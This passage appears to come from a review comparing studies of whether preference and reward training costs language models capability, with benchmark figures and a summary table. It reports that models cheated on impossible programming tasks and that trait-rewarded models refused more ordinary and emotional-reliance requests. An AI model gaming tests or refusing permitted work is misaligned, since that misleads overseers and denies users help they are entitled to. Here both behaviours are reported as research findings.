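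The paper's own results count against this explanation. Training all the weights on the same data raised the second-turn score from 7.01 to 7.80, and doubling the strength raised it to 8.28. The other three models tested also had higher second-turn scores at strength 2 than at strength 0, even with the extra layer. The loss seems to come from combining this model with the single trained layer, not from preference training in general. A company that trains only a small part of its network to limit damage may want to check whether that restriction is itself harmful.

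Too much strength can also harm the ability that the training targets. In another experiment, the starting model was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and the tuned model was DeepScaleR, a version trained further on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues trained new copies of the starting model to imitate mixtures at different strengths. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 80.2% for the starting model, 85.2% at strength 1.5 and 81.6% at strength 10, while the reasoning became steadily shorter. On AIME25, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 30.8%, then fell to 25.0%.

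Under the formula, three successive rounds at strength 2 should be equivalent to one at strength 8, but the resulting model scored only 75.9% on MATH-500, lower than both the starting model and the model at strength 10. Errors in the approximation may build up from one round to the next.

The method is most useful to the company as a measuring tool. The company could keep its chat model from before the tact training, mix it with the tact-trained model at five or six strengths, and test each mixture on tact and chemistry. If chemistry falls sharply only beyond a certain strength, the company can release a mixture below that strength without another reinforcement-learning run.

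### Rewarding good conduct during OpenAI's training

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) is the most recent of the four studies. It replaced 5% of the data in a standard reinforcement-learning mix with synthetic conversations that reward 15 traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation came with written criteria for a good response, so the reward didn't come from a small model trained on preferences. The study has the best baseline of the four, because the baseline started from the same checkpoint and used the same amount of computing, all of it on the standard mix.

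The training clearly changed behaviour. The average score on unseen trait conversations rose from 0.406 to 0.607, and the model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety, honesty and advice on health. It also scored higher on every test of capability:

| Test | Baseline | With trait rewards | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
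| HMMT, competition mathematics | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

The first three results rule out an important loss if the margin is two points. The instruction-following result doesn't, because its 90% interval extends down to about −2.7. That is unfortunate, because instruction-following was the skill that preference training damaged in the Nemotron models.

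The gains are surprisingly large for a change to 5% of the data, and the study doesn't establish their cause. Another pair of training runs might give smaller gains or none. The comparison also measures harm only relative to ordinary reinforcement learning. If ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered a skill by five points and the trait run had lowered it by four, the comparison would show a gain of one point.

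Another control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This model was no better than the baseline on any of ten behaviour and health tests, while the trait rewards significantly improved results on seven. The trait rewards therefore caused the change in behaviour, not the new prompts. Jagadeesh and colleagues used this control only for behaviour, and a company would want the same comparison for chemistry.

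The model also refused more requests, a drawback that the capability tests missed. In everyday conversations, the refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. On tests of emotional reliance, which are closer to the conversations a tactful model would have, it rose by 33 percentage points. Some of those refusals may be appropriate. The additional refusals don't explain the better behaviour, which remained in 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered.

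When the researchers limited the trait conversations to health, the model also cheated less on impossible programming tasks, and its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This effect was welcome, but it shows that rewarding conduct in one subject can change conduct in a very different one. The company therefore can't assume that a tact reward will affect only conversations about bad news.

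### The studies side by side

The table adds the Reddit-vote experiment by Scott and Roberts and the alignment-tax experiment by Lin and colleagues. In the studies listed, only Xu and colleagues trained a finished chat model against a separate, learned reward model for a new quality, and only Scott and Roberts used a reward model as small as 1 billion parameters. Changes are in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

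| Study | Starting model | Added reward | Baseline | Main results | Part of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | OpenLLaMA-3B after supervised fine-tuning | Reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness | Starting model | Reading and translation fell steadily; common sense rose, then fell | Performance |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2-chat 7B, already preference-tuned | 7B reward model for reliability | Original model; equal run with a helpfulness reward | No significant MMLU loss reported; GSM8K −7.6 against the original without a system prompt, −0.4 against the equal run | Knowledge and performance |
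| Wang, Lee and colleagues, preference stage | 8B reasoning model after supervised fine-tuning | 72B reward model for preferences | Checkpoint before the stage | MMLU +0.3, GPQA +3.1, IFEval −20.8 | Knowledge and performance |
| Wang, Lee and colleagues, instruction stage | The same model after preference training | Program that checks instructions, with a gated preference reward | Checkpoint before the stage | IFEval +37.8, MMLU −0.1, MMLU-Pro −1.4, ArenaHard −3.6 | Knowledge and performance |
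| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization, no reward model | Strength 0 | At strength 2, second-turn rating −1.43 out of 10 with one trained layer, +1.27 with all weights trained | Performance |
| Scott and Roberts | Six models without preference tuning | 1B reward model for Reddit votes | Starting models | MMLU −0.2 to −3.0 across 12 comparisons | Small reward model, and knowledge |
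| Jagadeesh and colleagues | OpenAI model in standard reinforcement learning | Written criteria for 15 traits, in 5% of the data | Run with equal computing | GPQA +4.7, SWE-Bench Pro +7.1, everyday refusals +1.2 | Knowledge and performance, relative to the baseline only |
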